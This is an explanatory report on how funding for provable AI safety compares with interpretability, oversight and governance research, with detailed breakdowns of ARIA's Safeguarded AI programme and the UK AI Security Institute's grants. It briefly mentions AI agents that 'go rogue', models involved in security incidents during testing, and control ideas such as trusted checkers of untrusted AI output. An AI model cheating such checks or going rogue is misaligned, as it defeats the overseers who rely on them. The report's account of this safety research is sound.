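# Funding for provable AI safety compared with interpretability, oversight and governance research

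## What is being compared, and what a funding figure means

Provable AI safety, which its proponents also call guaranteed safe AI, is research that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system, or something the system has produced, meets a stated safety specification. It draws on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system precisely and proving that it meets its specification. Most AI safety work relies instead on testing, in which developers try a model on many inputs, look for bad behaviour and correct what they find. Testing cannot cover every input or every situation in which people will use the model, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. Supporters of provable safety want this stronger evidence before anyone relies on very capable systems.

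Governments, charities and companies fund this work, as well as interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour), scalable oversight (methods by which people, helped by AI, can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves) and AI governance research (on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer AI). It is hard to establish how the money is divided among these four areas, because funders seldom label their grants with these names and the areas are not sharply defined. The total for provable safety depends on whether the definition covers only a few programmes and some small nonprofits or also includes a good part of all research on software verification.

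### The four areas

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* set out the usual design for provable safety, and a later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarises its three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings that can be used to work out the consequences of a given output. A safety specification states the property that the system must satisfy. A verifier checks that the system satisfies it, relative to the world model. For example, suppose an AI system controls a machine, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance that a particular part will exceed 15°C while the machine runs. The AI proposes a plan, the world model gives the temperatures that could result, and the verifier approves the plan only if it can prove that the plan meets the 1% limit.

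Such a guarantee holds for the model, and critics object that any model of the world leaves things out. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts this but replies that a model can be vague without being wrong. For example, a model may claim only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on this claim holds as long as the claim is true. Building such models takes a great deal of labour at present. SAILS, one project that builds them, applies the approach to pharmaceutical supply chains with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme that includes SAILS, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Funding for provable safety can therefore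 pay for daily work that resembles operations research.

Other researchers try to prove properties of the AI system itself. In May, Gagandeep Singh presented methods for certifying properties of language models at the GSAI Seminar (2026), a series of talks on guaranteed safe AI. These properties include whether a model writes secure code and how likely a conversation with it is to turn catastrophic.

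Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is evidence about how a model represents things, but it does not mathematically prove what the model will do next.

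CriticGPT is a good example of scalable oversight. OpenAI trained this model in 2024 to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, so that human reviewers, who still make the judgement, would miss fewer of them. AI governance research is about what governments and institutions should do. For example, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues examined in 2024 how states could use their control over advanced computer chips to monitor and steer AI development. The cost of running a regulator does not count as research.

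Actual programmes span these categories. *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), Ammann's thesis directing ARIA's programme, lists scalable oversight among the capabilities she wants developed. By this she means tools that let people keep a grounded understanding of research that AI agents carry out far faster than people could. Another part of the programme covers how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, and how institutions can stay accountable once they rely on machine-checked proofs. Classifying the money by content would move part of it to scalable oversight and part to governance, whereas classifying it by the government's purpose in giving it would keep all of it under provable safety.

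The funding figure for the British government's Alignment Project, a research fund led by its AI Security Institute, also combines different kinds of research. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the July 2025 announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the fund at over £15 million and said its aims included ensuring that AI systems remain transparent and responsive to human oversight. Those aims suggest interpretability and scalable oversight, respectively, but the single figure covers both, along with everything else the fund supports, so an analyst would need the list of projects to divide it.

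### Core, adjacent and general

Funding varies in how closely it relates to provable safety. Core funding is money whose stated purpose is provable safety. ARIA's programme, with a budget of £59 million (about $79 million), is the clearest example.

Adjacent funding pays for theorem proving or software verification that provable safety could use, but the funder gave it for another purpose. Microsoft's work on its own cryptographic software is an example. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, were translated into Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a machine can check). AI agents then wrote most of the proofs, and a small trusted component of Lean checked every step, so nobody had to trust the agents. The project produced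 237,000 lines of Lean covering 16,700 lines of program code. Microsoft wants dependable cryptography in its products, but provable safety researchers hope to use the same method, checking an untrusted AI's output with a trusted checker, much more widely.

General formal-methods research is a broader category, which people have pursued for decades to verify particular chips, control systems and programs. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a $20 million initiative of this kind. Its *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* warns that the new cryptography Ethereum needs to withstand quantum computers might contain subtle bugs. Proofs that rule out such bugs benefit the blockchain whether or not anyone works on AI safety.

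Whether money counts as adjacent or general is a matter of judgement. A workable test is whether a provable-safety team could reuse what the money bought. The translation tool that Ho and colleagues extended passes easily because it will work on many other programs, but the finished proof about one SymCrypt algorithm is useful mainly to people who run SymCrypt. Under a strict test, a single project therefore has an adjacent part and a general part, and no published budget separates them. Anyone who applies the test generously can make the adjacent total very large.

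The border between core and adjacent also gives odd results, though it looks firmer because funders usually state their purposes. Curve25519-dalek is a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal depends on. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which develops open-source verification tools with Max Tegmark's research group, verified the library with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The foundation's project page, *Formally Verifying*, gives an ordinary security reason for the work, which is that proof removes whole classes of bugs from software many people rely on.

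In August 2026 a second proof of the same library appeared. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent statements of what the library's public functions should do and a fixed set of trusted mathematical facts, but no access to the earlier proof. The agent wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, partly funded the work. The proof establishes that the code computes what the statements require but, as Sun and colleagues point out, not that the cryptography is secure, that the code leaks nothing through its timing, or that the statements are the right ones.

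It is debatable whether either proof counts as AI safety. The library contains no AI, people wrote its code, and neither proof involves a model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends one specific use of formal methods and states that it does not defend their use for AI safety in general. That is a reason to leave both proofs out.

But people in the field treat such work as part of it. Tegmark presented the verification of Signal in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*. At the March session of the GSAI Seminar (2026), Theodore Ehrenborg presented a set of test problems drawn from the same library and reported that GPT-5-mini could reproduce 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Ammann includes cryptographic components among the AI-made products that should one day carry guarantees. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists among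 the field's outputs a benchmark in which a model must write a program that provably meets a given formal specification. The rationale is that AI systems will soon write most software, and that if an AI can prove its code correct, people can use the code without trusting the AI.

If projects are classified by the funder's purpose, the foundation's proof is core and the DARPA-supported one is adjacent, though they concern the same code. This is awkward, and it means a charity could raise the core funding figure by renaming an existing verification grant, without changing any research. Judging every project by its content would require far more information than grant records hold and lead to more disagreement. Purpose is the better basis for a first count, provided that adjacent funding is reported as a separate figure.

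Choices like these have shaped the totals from the start. One of the earliest tallies came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It covered organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out verification research in mainstream computer science because its relevance was hard to assess and its budgets were hard to obtain. Those reasons were fair, but the rule would have excluded the SymCrypt proofs, however useful they turned out to be. Anyone who read the total as all the world's spending on making AI verifiably safe would have been badly misled. The tally also excluded near-term AI policy, so its figure for governance was low too.

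### Promised, assigned and spent

A funding figure can also refer to a commitment, an award or expenditure. A commitment is the total a funder promises, an award is what it has assigned to a named recipient, and expenditure is what the recipient has spent. These amounts can differ widely. When Ammann published her thesis in May 2026, ARIA had assigned all the money for the programme's tools but still had money to allocate for applications. Part of the £59 million therefore had no recipient yet, and much of the rest was unspent because the programme runs to the end of 2027.

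The 2017 tally, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, tried to count money in the year it was spent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Because university administrations take months to release a grant, the tally assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. Counting grants by award date would have put the whole amount in 2015 and shown a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall.

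Few funders publish enough to support a schedule like that, so the usual way to get a yearly figure from a multi-year sum is to divide it by the number of years it covers. The result is a fair average, but it poorly reflects funding in any single year. This method also requires a stated period, which many announcements lack, and a sum without one should be left as a total. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, listed £10 million per year for research on how AI will reshape jobs, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative with no period attached.

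Accurate funding figures for the same grant can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, Foundation A promises 12 million to Institute B for four years of work. B keeps 9 million for its own researchers and grants the other 3 million to a university group.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | A's announcement | The whole commitment |
| 3 million | 12 million divided by four years | The average yearly rate |
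| 15 million | A's grant list (12 million) plus B's grant list (3 million) | Nothing real: the university's 3 million counts twice |

The yearly rate and the sum passed on are both 3 million only because of the numbers chosen. The errors can also combine. Adding the two lists and then dividing by four gives 3.75 million a year, which is 25% too high but looks unremarkable. If the money followed the tally's schedule for the 2015 grants, the recipients would spend nothing in the first year, about 4.4 million in the second, 3.7 million in the third and 3.8 million after that.

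B's role in the example is regranting, where one funder gives through another and the same money appears in two records. SAIRC, a research centre on AI strategy, is a real case. Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded it through the Future of Life Institute. The 2017 tally listed the money once, under the Oxford institute that ran the project, with a warning that other duplicates might remain. Joint funding creates the same problem without an intermediary. When a research nonprofit announces a combined total, as in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, each contribution can appear again in the giver's own list. ARIA is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, so adding their budgets together risks counting some public money twice. Counting each sum once, at the organisation that does the work, avoids this where the records allow it.

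Even a clean yearly figure is only a rough measure of effort. In an example from the 2017 tally, a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, so total spending would rise though the same person was doing the work. Automation, by contrast, now lowers the cost of some work. The first proof of Curve25519-dalek took three people five months, by their own account, while the agent's proof cost $466.99 in model usage fees. Sun and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, since people had prepared the agent's inputs and worked out the order of its proofs. Even so, where much of the labour is writing proofs, a small budget may buy more than it did two years ago.

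This report gives sums in the currency of their source and converts pounds at about $1.34, a rate based on reports from October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News, in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, equated £120 million with $161 million, and CNA, in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, printed an equivalent rate of 0.7472 pounds to the dollar. Using a single rate ignores the pound's movement in earlier years, but this error is small compared with the others described here. Mislabelled currencies can cause larger errors. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gave the cost of a new British laboratory as "100 million euro ($134 million)", but the government had announced £100 million, and the dollar figure is right only for pounds.

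## Budget and awards of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Any estimate of core funding for provable safety depends heavily on how one interprets ARIA's £59 million. ARIA publishes this total and set a budget for almost every call for proposals. Its programme pages list the funded projects without amounts, and there appears to be no public figure for what the teams have spent. A breakdown therefore has to start from the amounts ARIA offered, most of which were maximums. ARIA withdrew two of these offers.

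### The calls under the original plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, launched the programme in 2024. He planned to apply the usual design for provable safety by building a "gatekeeper" that would check another AI's proposals for running systems such as energy grids. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing the models, specifications and proofs. One organisation would then adapt frontier AI models to use the tools, and other teams would test the result in industry.

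In its first funding call for the programme, in April 2024, ARIA offered mathematicians up to £3.5 million for the first year of theoretical work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, so if it stayed within that ceiling, the average was at most about £160,000 per project that year.

For example, Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham concerns supermartingale certificates, which put an upper limit on the chance that a system with random behaviour will ever reach an unsafe state. A certificate is a function that gives every state a number of zero or more, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average as the system runs. If its value in the starting state is 0.01, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI can do the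 searching.

The £3.5 million covers only one year. In August 2026, more than two years after the call closed, 15 of the 22 projects were still active. If those 15 continued for a second year at the same average cost, they would have needed about £2.4 million more. This figure is a rough guess because ARIA's pages give no total for theory.

The largest tooling call, which opened in February 2025, was for software to store models and proofs, and interfaces for people to work with them. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI*, £14.2 million was available for three to six teams, or between £2.4 million and £4.7 million each. ARIA expected the teams to finish by September 2027. In the storage system that Ammann now describes, many AI agents work in parallel on their own copies, and the system can refuse a new theorem unless it has a proof that the checker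 accepts.

ARIA funded the programme's sociotechnical work through a smaller call. In this work, economists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists study acceptable risks and accountable institutions. Innovate UK Business Connect listed the budget as £3.4 million over up to 18 months. ARIA funded six teams, an average of about £570,000 each if it awarded the full budget. It also planned a second phase to evaluate the effects on society, but apparently did not publish an amount for it.

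The machine-learning call was the largest item in the plan. In April 2025 ARIA offered a total of £1 million to as many as five teams, each of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. It would then give £18 million to a single nonprofit. Five teams would receive an average of £200,000 each in the first stage, for at most seven person-months of work. That is expensive for a proposal, which suggests that ARIA set the £1 million ceiling well above the likely cost.

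ARIA intended the £18 million to answer the objection that, even if people could specify safety in the real world, training an AI system to provably satisfy the specification would cost too much to be competitive. The winner would have trained AI to build mathematical models from experts' knowledge, reason consistently with those models, verify proposed actions and control physical systems within proven limits. ARIA warned from the start that it might not choose a winner.

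ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for the industrial pilots and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine funded teams. If they had shared the full £5.4 million, each would have received £600,000 on average, about 1% of the £59 million that such announcements usually quote.

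ARIA's tender notice for the applications work mentions "the total funding value" but gives no figure. Its short description is instead a call for proposals for the theory programme, presumably copied from the earlier notice. The notice allows ARIA to add money, scope and time to any contract after awarding it, so even a full list of awards as first signed might understate the final cost.

### Why ARIA changed course

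ARIA stopped the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025. Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

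This reasoning is convincing for writing code and proofs, which frontier companies have strong reasons to improve. It is less convincing for the first of the award's four objectives, turning experts' knowledge of a physical system into a sound mathematical model. The METR data that Dalrymple cited concern software tasks and provide little evidence about this kind of modelling. The award would also have created an organisation with unusually strict security and governance, because ARIA thought the resulting capabilities could be misused. Ammann's revised thesis includes research on governing the technology but no comparable organisation.

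Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling to widen the scope of the tooling work and speed it up. The tools, originally intended mainly for AI that controls physical systems, now also cover software, hardware and the auditing of groups of AI agents. Dalrymple expected frontier companies to train their models on tasks built with these tools, since a proof checker gives feedback that a model cannot easily cheat. Such training would make the tools more useful, but public money for provable safety may then also help make commercial models more capable.

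ARIA next dropped the £8.4 million second phase of its applications funding. It let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. ARIA had hoped the pilots would show that companies could offer powerful AI through a restricted interface, which would be much less risky than a general chat interface. The plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that the hypothesis had proved false. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

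Fast progress in AI is a reason to fund different work with the same aim. The loss of the gatekeeper plan is more serious, because it means ARIA no longer expects to show governments and companies a safer way to release powerful AI in time for them to adopt it. Both changes also removed work close to the original idea of provable safety, in which the proof covers what an AI system does in the physical world.

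Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became its director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory post. ARIA also renumbered its technical areas. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2025 documents but has meant applications since May 2026, so anyone who matches budgets by label could wrongly attribute the cancelled £18 million to cybersecurity.

### The cybersecurity awards

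On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build important software and prove its main security properties. It expected to fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one "red team" with £2–3 million to attack what they built. Work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team tries to break it in the seventh week, and in the eighth the blue team reviews the attacks and picks its next target.

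Attackers now use AI to find software flaws faster, and testing and repairing one flaw at a time may not keep up. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but proofs have taken an enormous amount of work. ARIA's example is seL4, a small operating-system core, whose verification took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI could reduce that work. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Benchmark tasks are easier than production software, but the AI-written proof of Curve25519-dalek from August 2026 is newer evidence that AI is getting closer to verifying production software.

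ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. That is more projects and more money than outlined in the call. The targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Much of this money may go on computing. ARIA expected a typical blue team to have two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Projects that run for the full 15 months, until the end of November 2027, would complete about eight cycles and could spend £1.6 million on computing, or 58% of an average award. If all eight projects had teams of that size, the £22 million would support only 16 to 32 people. This part of the programme would therefore look much smaller in a comparison by number of researchers than in one by funding.

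The call also remains open. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a round that began on 4 September 2026, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund a small number of further blue teams and may fund none in a given round. The £22 million already awarded came from this call and exceeds the £20 million budget still listed in ARIA's *Funding*. Two more blue teams would add £5–7 million to the total awarded.

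### Comparing the parts with £59 million

The published amounts fit within £59 million under the original plan, but they exceed it after the change of course.

| Part of the programme | Original plan (£ million) | After the change (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Sociotechnical work, first phase | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Machine learning, proposals | 1.0 | 1.0 |
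| Machine learning, main award | 18.0 | – |
| Further tooling | – | 18.0 |
| Applications, pilots | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Applications, second phase | 8.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity | – | 22.0 |
| **Total** | **53.9** | **67.5** |

The original calls left £5.1 million for later years of theory and for the second sociotechnical phase. Dropping the second applications phase freed another £8.4 million, for a total of £13.5 million. The cybersecurity awards cost £22 million, so ARIA needed another £8.5 million from elsewhere, and more to cover the continuing theory projects.

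Spending below the ceilings might explain some of the difference. The five older calls that went ahead had a combined ceiling of £27.5 million, and they would have had to cost 31% less than that to explain all of it. The call for machine-learning proposals may well have cost less than £1 million, but the theory work has continued far beyond its first year.

Alternatively, the £18 million may not all have become new tooling contracts. If £59 million is a firm limit and the awards for cybersecurity, the pilots and the machine-learning proposals used their full budgets, £30.6 million is left for tooling. The three older tooling calls account for £21.1 million of that, so the increase could be at most £9.5 million, about half of what ARIA said it moved. The categories might also overlap, since ARIA listed the proof infrastructure among the targets it wanted cybersecurity teams to verify.

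ARIA may also have added money without changing the headline figure. Other budgets may fund some of the work too. Galois, a formal methods company, is building a test of how well AI can verify code and credits the funding to "Mathematics for Safe AI", ARIA's name for a wider research area. ARIA also awards grants of up to £500,000 within such areas, outside its programmes. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that ARIA is among the backers of the £27 million Alignment Project, although its share may be unrelated to Safeguarded AI.

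The public record does not show which explanation is right. £59 million is the better figure for comparisons because it is the only total ARIA gives. £67.5 million is a reasonable upper estimate. Adding up every budget ARIA has announced gives £75.9 million, which is too high because it includes £8.4 million for a phase that never took place.

### The yearly average

The programme began in mid-2024 and should run until the end of 2027. A budget of £59 million over those three and a half years averages about £17 million ($23 million) a year. The upper reading of £67.5 million would average about £19 million ($26 million) a year.

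Actual spending has probably been very uneven. Only the theory projects and the pilots could have spent much in the first twelve months, and their combined ceiling was £8.9 million. The £14.2 million infrastructure call did not close until April 2025. The cybersecurity projects have at most 15 months to spend £22 million, or nearly £18 million a year, excluding tooling. Spending in 2027 is therefore likely to be well above the average.

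This matters when comparing ARIA with a charity that reports a single year's accounts. Comparing the yearly figure of £17 million with another funder's spending in 2025 will probably overstate ARIA's share, and doing the same for 2027 will probably understate it. If ARIA does not replace the programme when it ends, the yearly figure will fall suddenly to zero.

### Whether verified software is core provable safety

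Most of the tooling is clearly core, because its stated purpose is to let people check what AI systems produce and it would still be useful for the original plan. The £22 million for cybersecurity is harder to classify. The teams it funds use AI to write software and prove properties of it, but much of that software has nothing to do with AI once it is finished.

One argument for counting it is that provable safety includes guarantees about an AI system's output, and the output here is AI-written code with a specification and a proof. A trusted program checks an untrusted AI's proposals, which is the same arrangement the gatekeeper was meant to use. Some of the targets also concern AI directly. ARIA has mentioned software that contains AI agents, and the call included the systems that run AI models.

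ARIA wants to protect ordinary software partly because it expects AI to give more attackers sophisticated skills. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares the effort needed to the campaign that fixed date errors in computers before 2000. On this view, provable safety should include defences against the misuse of AI as well as limits on AI systems.

The argument against counting this work as AI safety is that it is ordinary computer security. About a decade ago, DARPA's HACMS programme used verified software to protect vehicles, including a manned helicopter, from hackers, without today's AI. Secure software is valuable regardless of the idea of guaranteed safe AI. ARIA justified the call partly by the cost of cyberattacks, which it put at several trillion pounds a year worldwide, with 30–40% of that due to attacks through code alone. It is odd to count proofs as AI safety because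 an AI wrote them if the same proofs would count as cybersecurity when written by hand.

The two kinds of work also differ in difficulty. ARIA restricted the call to attacks that travel as data through a network or a machine, and argued that such attacks are bounded and can in principle be described completely. It excluded deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. This restriction makes proof practical, but it avoids the critics' objection that any model of the world leaves things out. Eight successful projects would show that AI can make formal methods much cheaper, but they would be weak evidence that anyone can prove an AI system safe in a hospital or on a power grid.

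ARIA acknowledges that, even for software, a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use, which is partly why it is funding a red team. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, more advanced AI is likely to remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

The disagreement is about whether provable safety is a method or a goal. People who see it as a method, in which a trusted checker makes an untrusted AI usable, will readily count the cybersecurity projects. Those who see it as the goal of keeping powerful AI systems from causing harm will count the containment of AI agents but probably not the Android code.

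If funding is classified by the funder's purpose, all £22 million belongs in the core figure, because ARIA gives it under a programme whose purpose is mathematical assurance for AI. This is defensible, but the £22 million deserves its own line, since moving it to adjacent funding would reduce the core figure from £59 million to £37 million. ARIA describes the eight projects but has not yet published the amount awarded to each, so an analyst who wanted to count only those that concern AI systems would have to use the average of £2.75 million per project.

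### Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust, a separate ARIA programme, could be confused with Safeguarded AI because ARIA files both under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere". It has a budget of £49.8 million and a different director, Alex Obadia. It aims to let AI agents that represent different people negotiate and cooperate securely, even when they have no reason to trust each other. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the programme includes grants for open-source agents and components, a track for fundamental research, and an "arena" in which agents will compete for prizes worth several million pounds.

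Only the research track has provable guarantees as its stated aim. ARIA plans to fund three research centres with £2–3 million each and four to twelve smaller teams. Assuming the smaller teams receive £500,000 each on average, the track would cost between £8 million and £15 million, or 16–30% of the programme.

Only part of that money would fund proofs. One of the track's four topics is a formal theory of attacks by AI agents, and another is the automatic design and verification of the protocols through which agents communicate. The other two are open-ended research and security mechanisms tied to physical devices. If the two formal topics received half of the money, they would get roughly £4–7.5 million. Some of the open-source components will also perform verification, but ARIA has not given them a separate budget.

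Scaling Trust should be counted as adjacent funding because ARIA created it to let agents do business securely on people's behalf, though provable safety researchers could use its theory of hostile agents and its verified protocols. Adding its full £49.8 million to Safeguarded AI would nearly double ARIA's apparent spending on provable safety, but most of the added money is for competitions and software with no commitment to proof.

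## Other government funding for AI safety research

Outside ARIA, governments seldom fund provable safety under that name. They fund AI safety or software verification as a whole, so an analyst has to check individual projects to find the work on proofs. The clearest example is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models and leads the Alignment Project.

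### The AI Security Institute's budget

The British government gave AISI £240 million (about $322 million) in its 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the money as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and according to Highways Magazine the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, about three and a half times the average for Safeguarded AI. If it covers only three years, the average would be £80 million.

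The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to the earlier £240 million, bringing the total to £360 million ($482 million). The government had previewed the increase a few days earlier, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern about AI after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Reports of the Budget don't say what period the £120 million covers, so this report gives no yearly figure for it.

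The same Budget included other funding that could be miscounted as AI safety research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, and £60 million for the first phase of a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence. The unit comes closest to oversight, but its job is to deal with incidents, so any research it does on supervising AI would be a by-product, and nobody has put a figure on that research.

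AISI's own budget is harder to classify because the institute does several jobs. The AI Security Institute's website lists testing leading models before release, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and advancing research in-house and through grants. The published figures do not show how the £240 million is divided among these. The new money is not broken down either. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports only that it will support AISI's testing and research.

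At most part of this sum counts as funding for governance research, even though AISI exists to inform governments and they could base standards on its test results. A laboratory that crash-tests cars is not researching traffic law, even if legislators read its reports. Similarly, most of what AISI tells ministers is the use of research in government, which is valuable, but funding it is different from funding research on governance.

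Counting AISI's funding as scalable oversight has a similar problem. When AISI tests how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, it measures a danger but does not give people a new way to supervise work they cannot check themselves. Some of AISI's in-house research does aim to provide one, and some probably belongs under interpretability, but saying how much would require a staff list or project budgets. The rule against counting regulators does not exclude AISI, because it works with AI companies and does not license them.

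It is best to list AISI's budget separately and assign money to the four areas only where a grant identifies the work. This leaves a lot of safety research unsorted, but sorting the rest would be worse, because £60 million a year is enough to determine which area receives the most funding, and the result would then depend on how the analyst labelled the money.

AISI has three main grant schemes, of which the Alignment Project is by far the largest. According to the UK government, the Challenge Fund has £5 million for subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives the size of each award as £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. AISI has also made 20 Systemic Safety grants, which the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes as seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most in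 total. These grants concern the infrastructure and social systems that people are introducing AI into. A few may amount to governance research, but neither scheme was set up to produce proofs, and this report counts both as "other".

The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British partnership of universities, intelligence agencies and industry, is separate from AISI, which is one of its partners under its former name, the AI Safety Institute. Sims reported in the trade magazine *Security Matters* that the laboratory received an initial £8.22 million from central government. Its purpose is to strengthen Britain's cyber defences, so its funding is at most related to AI safety research, and only to the extent that the laboratory works on verification.

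### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million), according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. For scale, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

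OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. It announced the same gift as $7.5 million and said that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, was helping to administer it. AISI also lists Renaissance Philanthropy as a backer. The gift could therefore appear in two currencies and under three names, and an analyst unfamiliar with the arrangement might not realize that the entries refer to the same money.

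The government-run programme's other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI. Governments must have contributed less than £21.4 million, because that figure also includes money from several other companies and charities.

AISI received more than 800 applications for the money, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The low success rate suggests that researchers would have used more money, though not necessarily on good projects, since AISI has not said how many of the rejected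 proposals it would have liked to fund.

The average award is £450,000 if the 60 projects share the full £27 million, but it is not certain that they do. In February the department described the £27 million as money available for research and promised a second round in the summer, which implies that some of it was still unassigned. By August, *The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Perhaps the first round used money once meant for the second. Either way, the £27 million now refers to money awarded, and it would be a mistake to add anything for a second round.

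AISI's original offer, reproduced in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), included up to £5 million of access to computing power alongside the grants. If that £5 million is part of the £27 million, the cash comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 per project. Cloud computing credits are useful to a team that trains or tests models, but a mathematician working on a theorem may hardly need them.

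A grant to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute, fully supports five researchers for two years, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). AISI's largest awards were £1 million, so each year of a researcher's time costs at most £100,000. If the grant were the average £450,000, each year would cost £45,000. If two years were typical of the 60 projects, the fund would be paying out about £13.5 million a year.

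### Sorting the projects

In endorsements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the project's advisers, computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, describe it as a search for "provable guarantees". If that description fits the whole fund, all £27 million might be core funding, and the total for provable safety would rise by nearly half.

The call for proposals was much wider than that. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* set two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists eleven research areas, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Cryptography, complexity theory and game theory are near the top, interpretability is eighth, and experiments on monitoring AI systems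 and attacking their safeguards are at the end.

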